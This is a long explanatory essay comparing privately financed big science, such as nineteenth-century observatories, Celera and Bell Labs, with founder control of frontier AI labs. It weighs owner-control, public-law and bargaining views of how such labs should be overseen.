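# What privately financed big science suggests about overseeing frontier AI built on individual fortunes

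## Private fortunes in big science and in frontier AI

Big science is research that needs instruments, data or staff so costly that few institutions can afford them. The physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised the term in 1961 with rockets, particle accelerators and research reactors in mind, all of which governments paid for. Until the Second World War, though, the great scientific instruments of the United States were telescopes, and private citizens bought nearly all of them. Many of those citizens were patrons, meaning people who pay for research from a private fortune, either by giving the money away or by owning the organisation that does the work.

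Training the most capable AI models is big science too, and the companies that do it are called frontier AI labs. The six that matter most here are SpaceX (which absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2026), Meta, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Some of these labs had a single, very rich founder, and in several a few founders hold most of the votes. This revives the old question of how freely the owner of a large private research effort should be able to run it when the results affect everybody else.

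### When private money led

Alexander MacDonald, an economist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated that private sources supplied 96.6% of what Americans spent on astronomical observatories between 1820 and 1940, according to Salter's (2017) review of his book *The Long Space Age*. The Space Review's review of the same book reports that John Quincy Adams, who became president in 1825, asked for a national observatory and Congress refused.

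"Private" money includes more than gifts from rich patrons. Townspeople helped pay for many of the early observatories through subscriptions, which gave them membership of the local astronomical society or a turn at the telescope. Individual rich businessmen began covering most of the cost only late in the nineteenth century, some out of curiosity and some perhaps to repair a bad reputation. The 96.6% figure is therefore good evidence that the state was nearly absent, but weaker evidence that great fortunes supplied all the money. It also covers only the years up to 1940, just before federal money for science began to grow very fast.

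The best-known of the big gifts came from James Lick, who made a fortune in California land and left part of it for a telescope more powerful than any yet built. MacDonald converts the cost of the Lick Observatory into modern money in two ways, and the answers are far apart. An index of prices suited to large building projects gives $188 million. Holding the cost constant as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, gives over $1.5 billion in 2015, which Salter notes is more than many major NASA missions cost. The second calculation is simple:

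cost in 2015 = cost at the time × (GDP in 2015 ÷ GDP at the time)

On this basis, the observatory took about 1/12,000 of a year's American output, and $1.5 billion was the same share of the 2015 economy. The figure shows how much of the country's resources one person could direct to a scientific instrument, not what rebuilding the telescope would cost. That seems the better measure for a question about private power, but it produces much larger numbers. *The Long Space Age* (MacDonald 2014), a lecture that preceded the book, illustrates the gap with Jules Verne's 1865 novel, in which the trip to the Moon costs $4 million. That is $1.3 billion adjusted for production workers' pay and $8 billion adjusted for GDP.

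The $1.5 billion estimate also depends on the year used. Salter says the Lick Observatory was finished in 1876, the year Lick died, but it opened in 1888. The American economy grew considerably in between, so the same sum was a larger share of GDP in 1876. If the estimate uses GDP from the 1870s, as the dates in both reviews suggest, using 1888 instead would give a lower figure, though still in the hundreds of millions.

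Even after a generous discount to the converted historical figures, the old patrons' spending compares well with that of the new ones. MacDonald puts Musk's founding investment in SpaceX at about $100 million. The Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade body, estimated that private investors put $2.5 billion into commercial spaceflight companies between 2004 and 2014. MacDonald compares this with $1.8 billion, in converted dollars, for private observatories in the 1870s alone. More than a dozen American observatories of the period each cost as large a share of the economy as a robotic spacecraft does today.

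Astronomy is only one of the fields in which a private owner ran research on a scale that governments matched late, or matched only with effort. The cases that bear most on AI are these:

- Lick's gift and the later money of Andrew Carnegie and the Rockefellers gave the United States the largest telescopes in the world, and left astronomers to settle who could use them.
- From 1998 Celera Genomics, a company led by Craig Venter, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to read human DNA and planned to sell access to the results.
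- Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, produced the transistor in 1947, and an antitrust settlement in 1956 obliged AT&T to license its patents.
- Howard Hughes, the aviator and industrialist, founded a medical research institute in 1953, gave it the whole of the Hughes Aircraft Company and remained its only trustee until 1976.
- Private owners have built submersibles for the deep sea, among them the *Titan*, an uncertified craft that imploded in 2023 and killed its builder and four others.
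- Alfred Loomis, a Wall Street financier, ran a private physics laboratory in a mansion at Tuxedo Park, New York, and in 1940 turned it to work on radar.

### First money, continuing money and control

When people say that a fortune built a laboratory, they may mean any of three things. The fortune may have supplied the first money, which starts a project before anyone else believes in it. It may supply the continuing money, which pays for staff and electricity. Or it may give its owner control, the power to choose the laboratory's leaders and decide what it does and publishes.

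Different people or institutions can fill these three roles. Lick supplied only the first money. He died before the telescope existed, and the University of California took over the observatory when it opened. Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, began on small sums from the Smithsonian Institution and sought army contracts during the First World War, but his work flourished only once the Guggenheim family, rich from mining, paid for it. In his case, a private fortune sustained work that others had first funded. Jeff Bezos has filled all three roles at the rocket company Blue Origin. In 2017 he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund it, as The Space Review noted at the time.

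The distinction matters for oversight because each role gives outsiders a different means of influence. An owner who pays every bill can continue without anyone's permission. When customers, lenders or a government provide the continuing money, they can ask for something in return, unless the owner has arranged to take their money without giving them votes.

Two legal devices account for much of that arranging in AI. The first is dual-class shares, where some shares carry more votes than others, so that founders can sell most of a company and still control it. If each founder's share has ten votes and everybody else's has one, the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than one share in eleven, or about 9% of the company. Such structures used to be unusual. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites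 figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, which show that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

The other device is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that its stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, adds that directors must also balance the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The law does not specify how much weight each consideration must get. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders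 can sue to enforce the duty to balance them, but members of the public cannot.

### Who paid for the AI labs, and who runs them

The position in early December 2026 is roughly this:

| Lab | First money | Who pays now | Who controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Elon Musk, about $100 million for SpaceX; Musk and outside investors for xAI | Starlink customers, lenders, public shareholders; Anthropic, $1.25 billion a month | Musk, with about 82% of the votes |
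| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer | Liang and outside investors, 155.5 billion yuan over two rounds in 2026 | Liang |
| Meta | Early investors in Facebook | Mostly advertisers | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of the votes |
| Alphabet | Early investors in Google | Advertisers and cloud customers; revenue of about $128 billion in the third quarter | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half the votes between them |
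| Anthropic | Rich individuals, among them Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried | Customers, $16.8 billion in the third quarter; Amazon, Google and public shareholders | Seven founders and a trust |
| OpenAI | Donors to a nonprofit, Musk among them | Customers, Microsoft and other investors | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation |

"Built on an individual fortune" describes SpaceX best. Musk used money he made from PayPal, a payments company, to build rockets, which led to Starlink, a satellite internet service. xAI began separately in 2023 and was never funded by Musk alone. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) cites a $6 billion funding round in May 2024, and *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs, disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI in January 2026. SpaceX took over xAI the following month.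 SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats the takeover, for accounting purposes, as a deal between companies "under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both.

SpaceX, the rocket company, now bears the AI lab's heavy costs. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion. The division built around Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, according to Fortune (2026), while the AI division lost $6.4 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. In the first quarter of 2026, AI accounted for $7.72 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending, and the company's cash fell by almost $9 billion. SpaceX then raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June. Anthropic, a competitor, is one of its largest customers. Its contract for computing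 power is worth $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is about four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

So even the richest person in the world no longer pays for a frontier lab with his own money. Forbes put Musk's wealth at $977.2 billion on 13 October, according to Occhino, but much of that is stock he cannot sell for a year after the listing. His fortune still gives him control. He owns about 45% of SpaceX and casts about 82% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

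DeepSeek was a purer case until June 2026, because Liang's hedge fund paid for it and it took no outside money. Liang was still the biggest investor in that month's funding round, which a national chip fund had been expected to lead. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan raised was his own money. Liang spoke like a patron, telling investors that DeepSeek's only interest was making its models more intelligent.

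DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) in its second round, in the autumn. State investors put in 27% of it, against 2% of the first round, according to Caijing's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. That is some 28 billion yuan of state money, more than Liang put into the first round. Company records also show the change in the kind of backer. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, among others, in a partnership that now holds 17.3% of the firm. Including the shares outsiders bought in June, the new investors own a little under a quarter. Liang can almost certainly outvote them, but share registers don't show whether a Chinese founder can ignore shareholders of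 that kind.

Meta and Alphabet are only partly examples of frontier AI built on individual fortunes, because nobody's fortune paid for their AI research. Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook as a student, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin started Google as graduate students. Outside investors supplied the early money, and advertising later made the founders rich. Google took in $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Caijing, so it can pay for a frontier lab out of sales. Bell Labs is a closer precedent, since a profitable business funded its research too. Meta and Alphabet resemble Lick or Hughes only in that their founders have kept control, which they did through dual-class shares.

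The seven people who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 also relied on other people's money rather than a fortune of their own. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of the first investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* recounts that Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought a stake of roughly 8%, which its bankruptcy estate sold in 2024. By then a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, so part of Anthropic's early funding was never his to invest.

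Money from companies and customers has since far exceeded what the early patrons put in. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year before, and that it raised $65 billion in a single round in May. Revenue for the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In November's initial public offering, Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer and existing holders sold the rest, all at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), so about $79 billion went to the company and $2 billion to those holders. The $81.3 billion total made it the largest initial offering in history, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

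Anthropic needs sums like these because of what it has promised to spend. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts for computing capacity, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel, and Mowshowitz puts all its commitments nearer $800 billion. An ordinary billionaire's fortune would cover very little of that. The founders' own fortunes came from the lab. Each holds about 240 million shares, by Lichtenberg's count, worth some $20 billion at the offering price, and each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake.

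OpenAI began closest to the old model of philanthropy. Musk, Sam Altman and other donors pledged $1 billion to a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019, and donations mattered little after that. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%, and the nonprofit held about 26% and the right to appoint the board. OpenAI has not yet gone public, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to in 2027.

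In an ordinary startup, the investors end up in charge. Fan and Nguyen describe the usual terms, under which venture capital firms take preferred shares and seats on the board, and through the board can hire and fire the managers. At the networking company NetScaler, the investor Sequoia finished with 60% and the founder with 3%. Most of the frontier labs have raised money without accepting those terms. Anthropic is the most extreme case. Before its offering grew to its final size, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) put Amazon and Google's combined stake at about 28.4%, nearly all of it in non-voting shares. The founders' controlling share carries 50.1% of the ordinary vote but no claim on the profits.

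## Three views on how to oversee a privately owned research giant

Anthropic's founders defend that arrangement as a protection for the public. To critics of founder control, it is the sort of thing the public needs protection from. The disagreement is much older than AI, and people's positions in it fall roughly into three:

- **The owner-control view**: a committed owner should decide, with little outside interference.
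- **The public-law view**: private research of public consequence must answer to rules that public bodies set and enforce.
- **The bargaining view**: governments should buy access, attach conditions to what owners want from them, and build public rivals.

Arguments fit these three labels more neatly than people do. Andrew Carnegie, the best-known defender of private patrons, wanted heavy taxes on the estates of the rich. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, four months after signing an open letter that said decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks.

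### Owner control

Carnegie published *Wealth*, his defence of the patron, in June 1889, while he was still making his fortune in steel. He assumed that free competition would always leave a few people very rich, and he thought society was better off for it. But he argued that a rich man should live modestly, provide for his dependants and treat the rest of his money as a trust fund, becoming "the sole agent and trustee for his poorer brethren".

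Someone could accept all of that and still want the rich man to hand his surplus to the treasury, so Carnegie also had to argue that the millionaire was more competent to manage it. He claimed that the millionaire had shown he could run things and would administer the money "far better" than the community would. He also thought that a large sum under one person's direction could achieve more than the same sum handed out in small amounts. Telescopes suit that argument well, and in a second essay later in 1889 he held up Lick's observatory as an example to other millionaires and suggested that somebody give the country a bigger telescope every few years.

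Carnegie did think a patron's freedom to direct his fortune should end at death. He wrote that "the man who dies thus rich dies disgraced," and he wanted the estate tax to fall on those who hadn't given their money away by then.

Later defenders of the patron put less weight on superior ability and more on not having to answer to impatient people. Donors have no "impatient investors, stockholders, customers, or voters to please", according to the National Center for Family Philanthropy (NCFP), an American association for donor families. They can therefore pay for projects that may fail or take decades. MacDonald's history of the observatories supplies the evidence from science. He sees the government space programme of the Cold War as the exception in a long American tradition of private exploration, to which Musk and Bezos are returning. A patron who wanted to see further into space did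 not have to persuade a committee that it was worth the money. MacDonald thinks many patrons also wanted to signal their wealth and public spirit, which would explain why they liked large telescopes with their names on them. Vanity does not make a donor's telescope work less well, but it may steer money towards the most visible projects.

Founders of listed companies have investors, but they argue that control lets them ignore the impatient ones. Larry Page promised in 2004 that Google's two classes of shares would let the company "take the long term view". Amuse on X's *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document* uses the same argument to defend Musk. The newsletter credits Google's share structure with Android and the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models.

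SpaceX's prospectus gives the company's mission as making life multiplanetary and ties Musk's pay to it. Fortune (2026) reported that he receives a special stock award in full only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and there is a colony on Mars. A defender of owner control would point out that ordinary shareholders are unlikely to vote for a Mars colony, so only somebody they cannot outvote can credibly promise one. Musk has more control at SpaceX, where nobody can overturn him, than he sought at Tesla in early 2024, when he wanted about 25% of the votes before he would build AI there. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) recalls that he described the right amount of control at the time as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

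Anthropic is a more unusual case because it wants control partly to turn money down. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) describes a draft filing, seen by Reuters reporters, that calls the company's seven controlling founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. As examples, it said it had not built image and video generators, which would have sold well, because it wanted the computing power for research and safety, and that it had limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities.

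Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation permits this sort of restraint but does not require it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that directors have "legal latitude" to hold back a risky system. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust that elects most of those directors, explains that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw that there were not yet outside limits on the companies building it. On that account, the owners' self-restraint substitutes for legal limits that do not yet exist.

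Anthropic has adopted something close to Carnegie's trusteeship. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Lichtenberg puts the initial stake at 846.8 million shares, which were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The fund might donate large sums to charities or pay groups of people directly, perhaps workers whom AI has harmed. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, whereas Carnegie meant to part with his money.

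The whole case depends on the owner staying both committed and right, and provides no remedy if the owner stops being either. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, Ya Libnan reports, after years of resisting shareholders who raised such matters at its annual meetings. Those shareholders could never outvote Zuckerberg. Musk can lose his job at SpaceX only if he votes against himself, as overseers of several large investment funds complained in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which speaks for American pension funds and other large shareholders, objected more generally. It told SpaceX that unequal voting rights tend to entrench managers and reduce a company's value over the longer term, and should lapse within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them (CII,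 2026).

Defenders of founder control can point to shareholder returns. Ritter's figures, reported in Lichtenberg, cover technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with unequal votes did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, while those with one class of shares did 2.4 points worse. This is decent evidence that powerful founders do not usually ruin their shareholders, but weaker evidence that the power helped, since founders who can demand extra votes probably have better companies to begin with. Three years is also too short to test the investors' complaint, which is about what happens once the founder's early judgment is out of date. Neither side's numbers cover people who own no shares, including the children Meta's critics were mostly worried about.

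Anthropic partly addresses the objection by dividing control among several people and an outside trust. But any four of the seven founders can direct the controlling vote, and, as Wise (2026) complains in *Anthropic IPO Live*, investors must take it on faith that the founders are fit to do so.

The owner-control view faces a harder problem in AI because a founder's votes protect only against shareholders, not against customers leaving or a rival releasing a better model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the people who can pause a release at Anthropic would still do so after the company missed a revenue target. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but won't slow development unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to make AI that speeds up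 AI research. The donor in the philanthropists' argument had no customers, whereas Anthropic needs revenue from customers to pay for its computing contracts. Its founders may be sincere and still have much less room to be patient than Lick had.

### Public law

The public-law view begins with the power that private money brings, whether or not its owner uses it well. In Bernholz, Cordelli and Reich, in *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies*, giving appears as a form of private power with political effects. The book's editors cite a policy analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science who feared that peer review and national priorities were losing ground in science to "the particular preferences of individuals with huge amounts of money". The argument runs roughly like this:

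1. Some private research changes the lives of people who have no part in it, because it settles what a society learns or because it exposes them to danger.
2. A decision with those effects is a public decision, whoever makes it.
3. In a democracy, the people who make public decisions need authority from the public, which must be able to remove or overrule them.
4. Neither wealth nor good intentions can supply that authority.
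5. So public bodies should decide the limits of such research and have the power to enforce them.

Most of the dispute with Carnegie is over the fourth step. His patron is a trustee who appoints himself, decides what the beneficiaries need and answers to nobody. An ordinary trustee answers to the beneficiaries, and a court can replace him if he neglects them.

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, defends that fourth step at length in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). The title reverses Bernard Mandeville's eighteenth-century thesis that private vices produce public benefits, as Claremont Review of Books' *Doing Good and Doing Well* explains. Saunders-Hastings accepts that donors may be generous and that their gifts may do good, but her complaint is about the relationship between giver and receiver. Examining Ethics' *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022)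 raises the point that a purely ethical assessment of the gift tends to miss this relationship. A donor may take over decisions that citizens ought to make together. A donor may also treat people as unable to judge their own interests, which is insulting even if the donor is right about those interests.

Anthropic's public benefit fund is a good test of how much weight this deserves. Suppose AI puts a great many people out of work and the fund sends them money. They would be better off than with nothing, but the company that changed their lives would also choose who gets help, how much and for how long, and they could not vote on any of it. If a legislature taxed the same company to pay for an unemployment benefit, recipients might get the same sum, and they could campaign to change it. That difference is most of what matters to Saunders-Hastings, though it would not matter to someone who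 cares only about the size of the cheque.

Theodore Lechterman, who also writes on philanthropy and democracy, proposes a more mechanical way of limiting influence. *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices* (Saunders-Hastings, 2023) describes the scheme from Lechterman's own book. Certain organisations could accept only vouchers, whose price would rise as a donor bought more, making influence more expensive as a donor acquired more of it. Shares with ten votes each have nearly the opposite effect, since they give founders influence without requiring them to own a matching share of the stock.

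In AI, the argument from consent carries more weight than the argument from paternalism. The passengers on the *Titan* signed waivers. Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and almost none of those people have agreed to anything. Owners who describe the risk in those terms can hardly object that it is a private matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't make that objection. When he was asked on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered that no one had, and said that this was one reason he favoured regulation.

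Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reached a similar conclusion after serving on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board had the formal power to overrule the lab's leader and used it, but he returned in less than a week. The following year, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One case doesn't prove the general claim, but few of its other supporters have tried self-governance themselves.

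People can hold the public-law view without being hostile to private money. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who has advised the United States government's AI Safety Institute, is among the sharpest critics of big philanthropy and also offers one of the best defences of it. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* quotes him as writing that foundations are "plutocratic" and that nobody should pretend otherwise. But he sees two ways they can help a democracy, both described in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). Many separate funders can weaken government orthodoxy about which public goods are worth having. Foundations can also look further ahead than businesses or elected officials and take risks that neither would take, an argument Reich calls "discovery".

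His book *Just Giving* (2018) relies mainly on discovery and adds a duty to future generations. Reich's position resembles the owner-control view, but with conditions. As CSIP's *Just Giving* summarises the proposal, the state should use subsidy and regulation to require foundations to take a long, experimental approach. A foundation that has found something useful would then bring it to the public, and democratic institutions, rather than the patron, would decide whether to adopt it.

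Frontier AI labs have largely skipped that second stage. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by common estimates it had 100 million users about two months later. No legislature had considered whether the experiment should move from the laboratory to the population. Reich's defence of private discovery therefore applies much better to a lab's research than to its product releases, and supporters of the owner-control view have to defend both.

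Some of Reich's readers think he concedes too much even to foundations. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* replies that the discovery argument "either proves too little or too much", and points out that it becomes much stronger when legislators are short-sighted. On that reasoning, the rich can claim more power when their democracy performs worse. Others observe that citizens could pool small donations to pay for long experiments themselves. Subscribers to the early American observatories did this, though buying the biggest telescope in the world took a fortune like Lick's.

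The best objection to the public-law view comes from the same history. Congress refused Adams his national observatory. If private astronomers had also needed government approval, the United States would have spent much of the nineteenth century without large telescopes. Requiring public authority for important research gives a veto to whoever holds office, including officials who are ignorant, hostile or eager to use the technology for themselves. The founders of AI labs take that last danger seriously. KSL reports that Anthropic has long worried that authoritarians might gain control of AI, and a government able to command every lab would be well placed to abuse them.

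Defenders of the public-law view can answer that authorisation should depend on who bears the risk. Lick's telescope endangered nobody, so he needed only the permission any builder needs. A rule limited to research that could seriously harm outsiders would not have covered the observatories. This answer works for telescopes, but it requires a regulator to decide in advance which research is dangerous, usually while knowing less than the owner does. To the concern that governments may abuse their power, defenders can reply that courts and elections limit governments, whereas Musk's voting rights at SpaceX do not expire. That reply is more reassuring about some governments than others.

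### Bargaining

On the bargaining view, governments should attach conditions to what owners want from them. Carnegie used the same method as a patron, with local governments that wanted his money. When he paid for a town's library, he usually required the town to provide the site and to spend a tenth of the gift's value in tax money on running it each year.

One view is that governments can bargain with even very rich owners, who need things that only governments can supply. A rocket company needs launch licences and radio spectrum. An AI lab needs power lines and permits for its data centres, and export licences if it wants to sell advanced technology abroad. Both also like government contracts. In return for any of these, a government can ask for time on an instrument, early access to a model, publication of data or something similar. An owner is also less likely to fight a condition in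 court if he agreed to it for his own benefit than if a legislature imposed it.

A state that can only buy, however, will have to accept the seller's account of what is possible and what it costs, so this view also calls for public rivals. The classic example comes from the biologist John Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, which read about a third of the human genome for the public project. In *The Common Thread* (2002), written with Georgina Ferry, he argued that the genome was a common inheritance that no company should control. He concluded that it should be read quickly and the results given away at once. There was no need to forbid Celera to sell the raw sequence if anyone could download a comparable one for free.

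Calling Sulston's side "public" is slightly misleading. The Wellcome Trust, which paid for most of the Sanger Centre's work, is a charity built on Henry Wellcome's pharmaceutical fortune, so one private fortune helped pay for the rival that kept another private effort in check. The project was public in that it released its data to everyone, which governments and charities together insisted on. This supports the bargaining view, since it suggests that the terms of funding can matter more than its source. But it also makes the genome weaker evidence than it first appears for what governments can do alone.

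Several writers have applied the idea to AI. In his 2023 talk *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued for models that the public builds for itself, which would face "political accountability, not just market accountability". In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal want the United States government to own computing infrastructure and employ its own AI engineers. They argue that a government that depends on a handful of contractors will pay too much and lose the ability to judge what it is buying. Switzerland has tried something similar. In September 2025, two of its federal universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and methods are all open to inspection.

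The obvious objection to funding a rival to the private labs is cost. The Human Genome Project cost roughly $3 billion over thirteen years, which governments and one large charity could afford. Anthropic pays $15 billion a year for computing power under its contract with SpaceX alone. The annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, has been about $9 billion. When the foundation launched a pilot programme in 2024 to give academics access to AI computing, it relied partly on contributions from Nvidia and Microsoft, so the programme was far from an independent rival.

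Advocates of public AI can reply that a public rival only has to be good enough for a school or a hospital to use if the private labs' terms became unreasonable, and that its staff only have to understand the technology well enough to tell when a company is misleading the government. Both are much cheaper than building the best model in the world. The reply works for prices and ordinary services, but less well for the dangers that only the most capable models create, because a public team two years behind may never have seen them.

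The genome is also an imperfect model because publishing a DNA sequence did little harm, so openness served the public interest. A public rival that published an AI model with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview would give it to criminals too. The bargaining view therefore has to separate access from publication. A government can require access for its own testers, or buy time on a model for university researchers, without asking the owner to release it to the world. These arrangements are more like allotting astronomers nights on a private telescope than like Sulston's free downloads.

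Supporters of public law object that a bargain can't bind an owner who is willing to go without the contract, and that it gives the public no say in what officials trade away.

### Where the views disagree about the facts

Each view relies partly on claims about how owners and governments behave, which we can check against history. But history can't settle whether people have a right to a say in decisions that turn out well for them.

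| Question | Owner control | Public law | Bargaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do owners share data and instruments unprompted? | Often, because they care about the results | When it suits them, which is not reliable | Mostly when a funder or a rival makes them |
| Do safety rules reach them? | Their own rules do, and sooner than the law | Only where a law covers private money | Where they want public money or permits |
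| Who can overrule them? | People who share the mission, if anyone | It has to be someone they did not choose | Whoever supplies what they cannot do without |
| Do governments keep any hold? | Enough, and more would do harm | Yes, if they legislate and enforce | Only while they have something to trade and somewhere else to go |

Whether a patron opened an observatory to outsiders matters less than whether he did so before or after anyone pressed him. Opening it unprompted supports the owner-control view, while opening it after a funding agency insisted supports the bargaining view, even though visiting astronomers might have the same access either way. Astronomers have disagreed about how far to trust the patron, with Jesse Greenstein speaking for the private observatories and Leo Goldberg for national ones open to all.

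We learn most about safety rules from cases in which an owner delayed or gave up something valuable to follow them, because a lab that keeps a promise without sacrificing anything has shown very little. Cases in which a rule existed but turned out not to apply because no public money was involved are also useful.

Formal powers should also be interpreted with caution, because a board that has never overruled its founder may have had no reason to, or may know that it would lose. Most of the evidence about who can overrule an owner comes from open conflicts, which are rare, and from what happened to the overseers afterwards.

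The clearest evidence that a government still has leverage over an owner is that it has refused him something he badly wanted, or insisted on a change, and still received the service it needed. If officials can't name a time this happened, they have either been very lucky in their suppliers or stopped asking for changes.

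## Sharing data: the human genome race and Bell Labs

The three views differ on whether private owners share their data unless a law, a funder or a rival makes them. The race to read the human genome tests this well, because a company and a public project produced the same kind of data at the same time under opposite rules. Bell Labs is a second test, because the 1956 settlement opened thousands of its patents at once. Economists have measured the effect on other people's research in both cases.

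### Why the public project released its data daily

A human genome is a string of about three billion chemical letters of DNA, and sequencing it means working out their order. Drug companies and makers of medical tests most wanted the genes, because those stretches carry the instructions for making proteins. The Human Genome Project began the work in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005.

In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to put new human sequence online, free to everyone, within about a day of producing it. The agreement became known as the Bermuda Principles. Biologists normally released data when they published a paper about it, and the earlier American rule for the project had given laboratories six months to release theirs.

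Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the agreement, which many people remember as an act of idealism, to the working habits of researchers who studied *C. elegans*, a tiny nematode worm. John Sulston and the American biologist Robert Waterston had both helped to map its genome. In the 1970s and 1980s, worm researchers had begun sharing maps long before publication, which helped them catch mistakes and coordinate their work. The human genome project needed to do both on a much larger scale. Its leaders also worried about gene patents, which are harder to get once a sequence is public.

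Other scientists in the project were less keen. Some feared that hasty release would spread errors, and Germany, Japan and France had data policies that conflicted with the new rule. The rule prevailed largely because the United States' National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Countries that wanted to stay in the project had to make exceptions to their policies, as Maxson Jones and colleagues describe. A laboratory that ignored the rule could expect this to count against its next grant application, according to Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*.

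So even academic scientists living on grants needed some pressure to share data. The worm researchers had shared without it, but their field was small and they depended on each other's maps.

### Celera's changing terms

In May 1998 the scientific instrument maker that sold the leading sequencing machines announced that it would back Craig Venter in a new firm, Celera, to read the whole genome within three years. The instrument maker could profit from the data and from selling machines to both sides of the race. Celera planned to charge subscribers for its database and search software, and to patent a few hundred genes of medical interest. It initially promised to release its human sequence every three months, but dropped that promise.

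The Wellcome Trust responded within days, faster than the governments did. It raised its funding for Sulston's Sanger Centre to £205 million, so that the centre could read a third of the genome instead of a sixth, and said it was ready to challenge gene patents in court.

The Bermuda Principles let Celera use everything its rival produced. Celera broke the entire genome into random fragments, read them, and had a computer piece them together from their overlaps. It read enough fragments to cover the genome about five times over, then added public data equivalent to about three more. Leaders of the public project later argued that the company's version depended heavily on theirs. Celera's scientists disputed that, and in 2004 they published a version assembled from their own fragments alone. Either way, the public data saved the company a good deal of sequencing.

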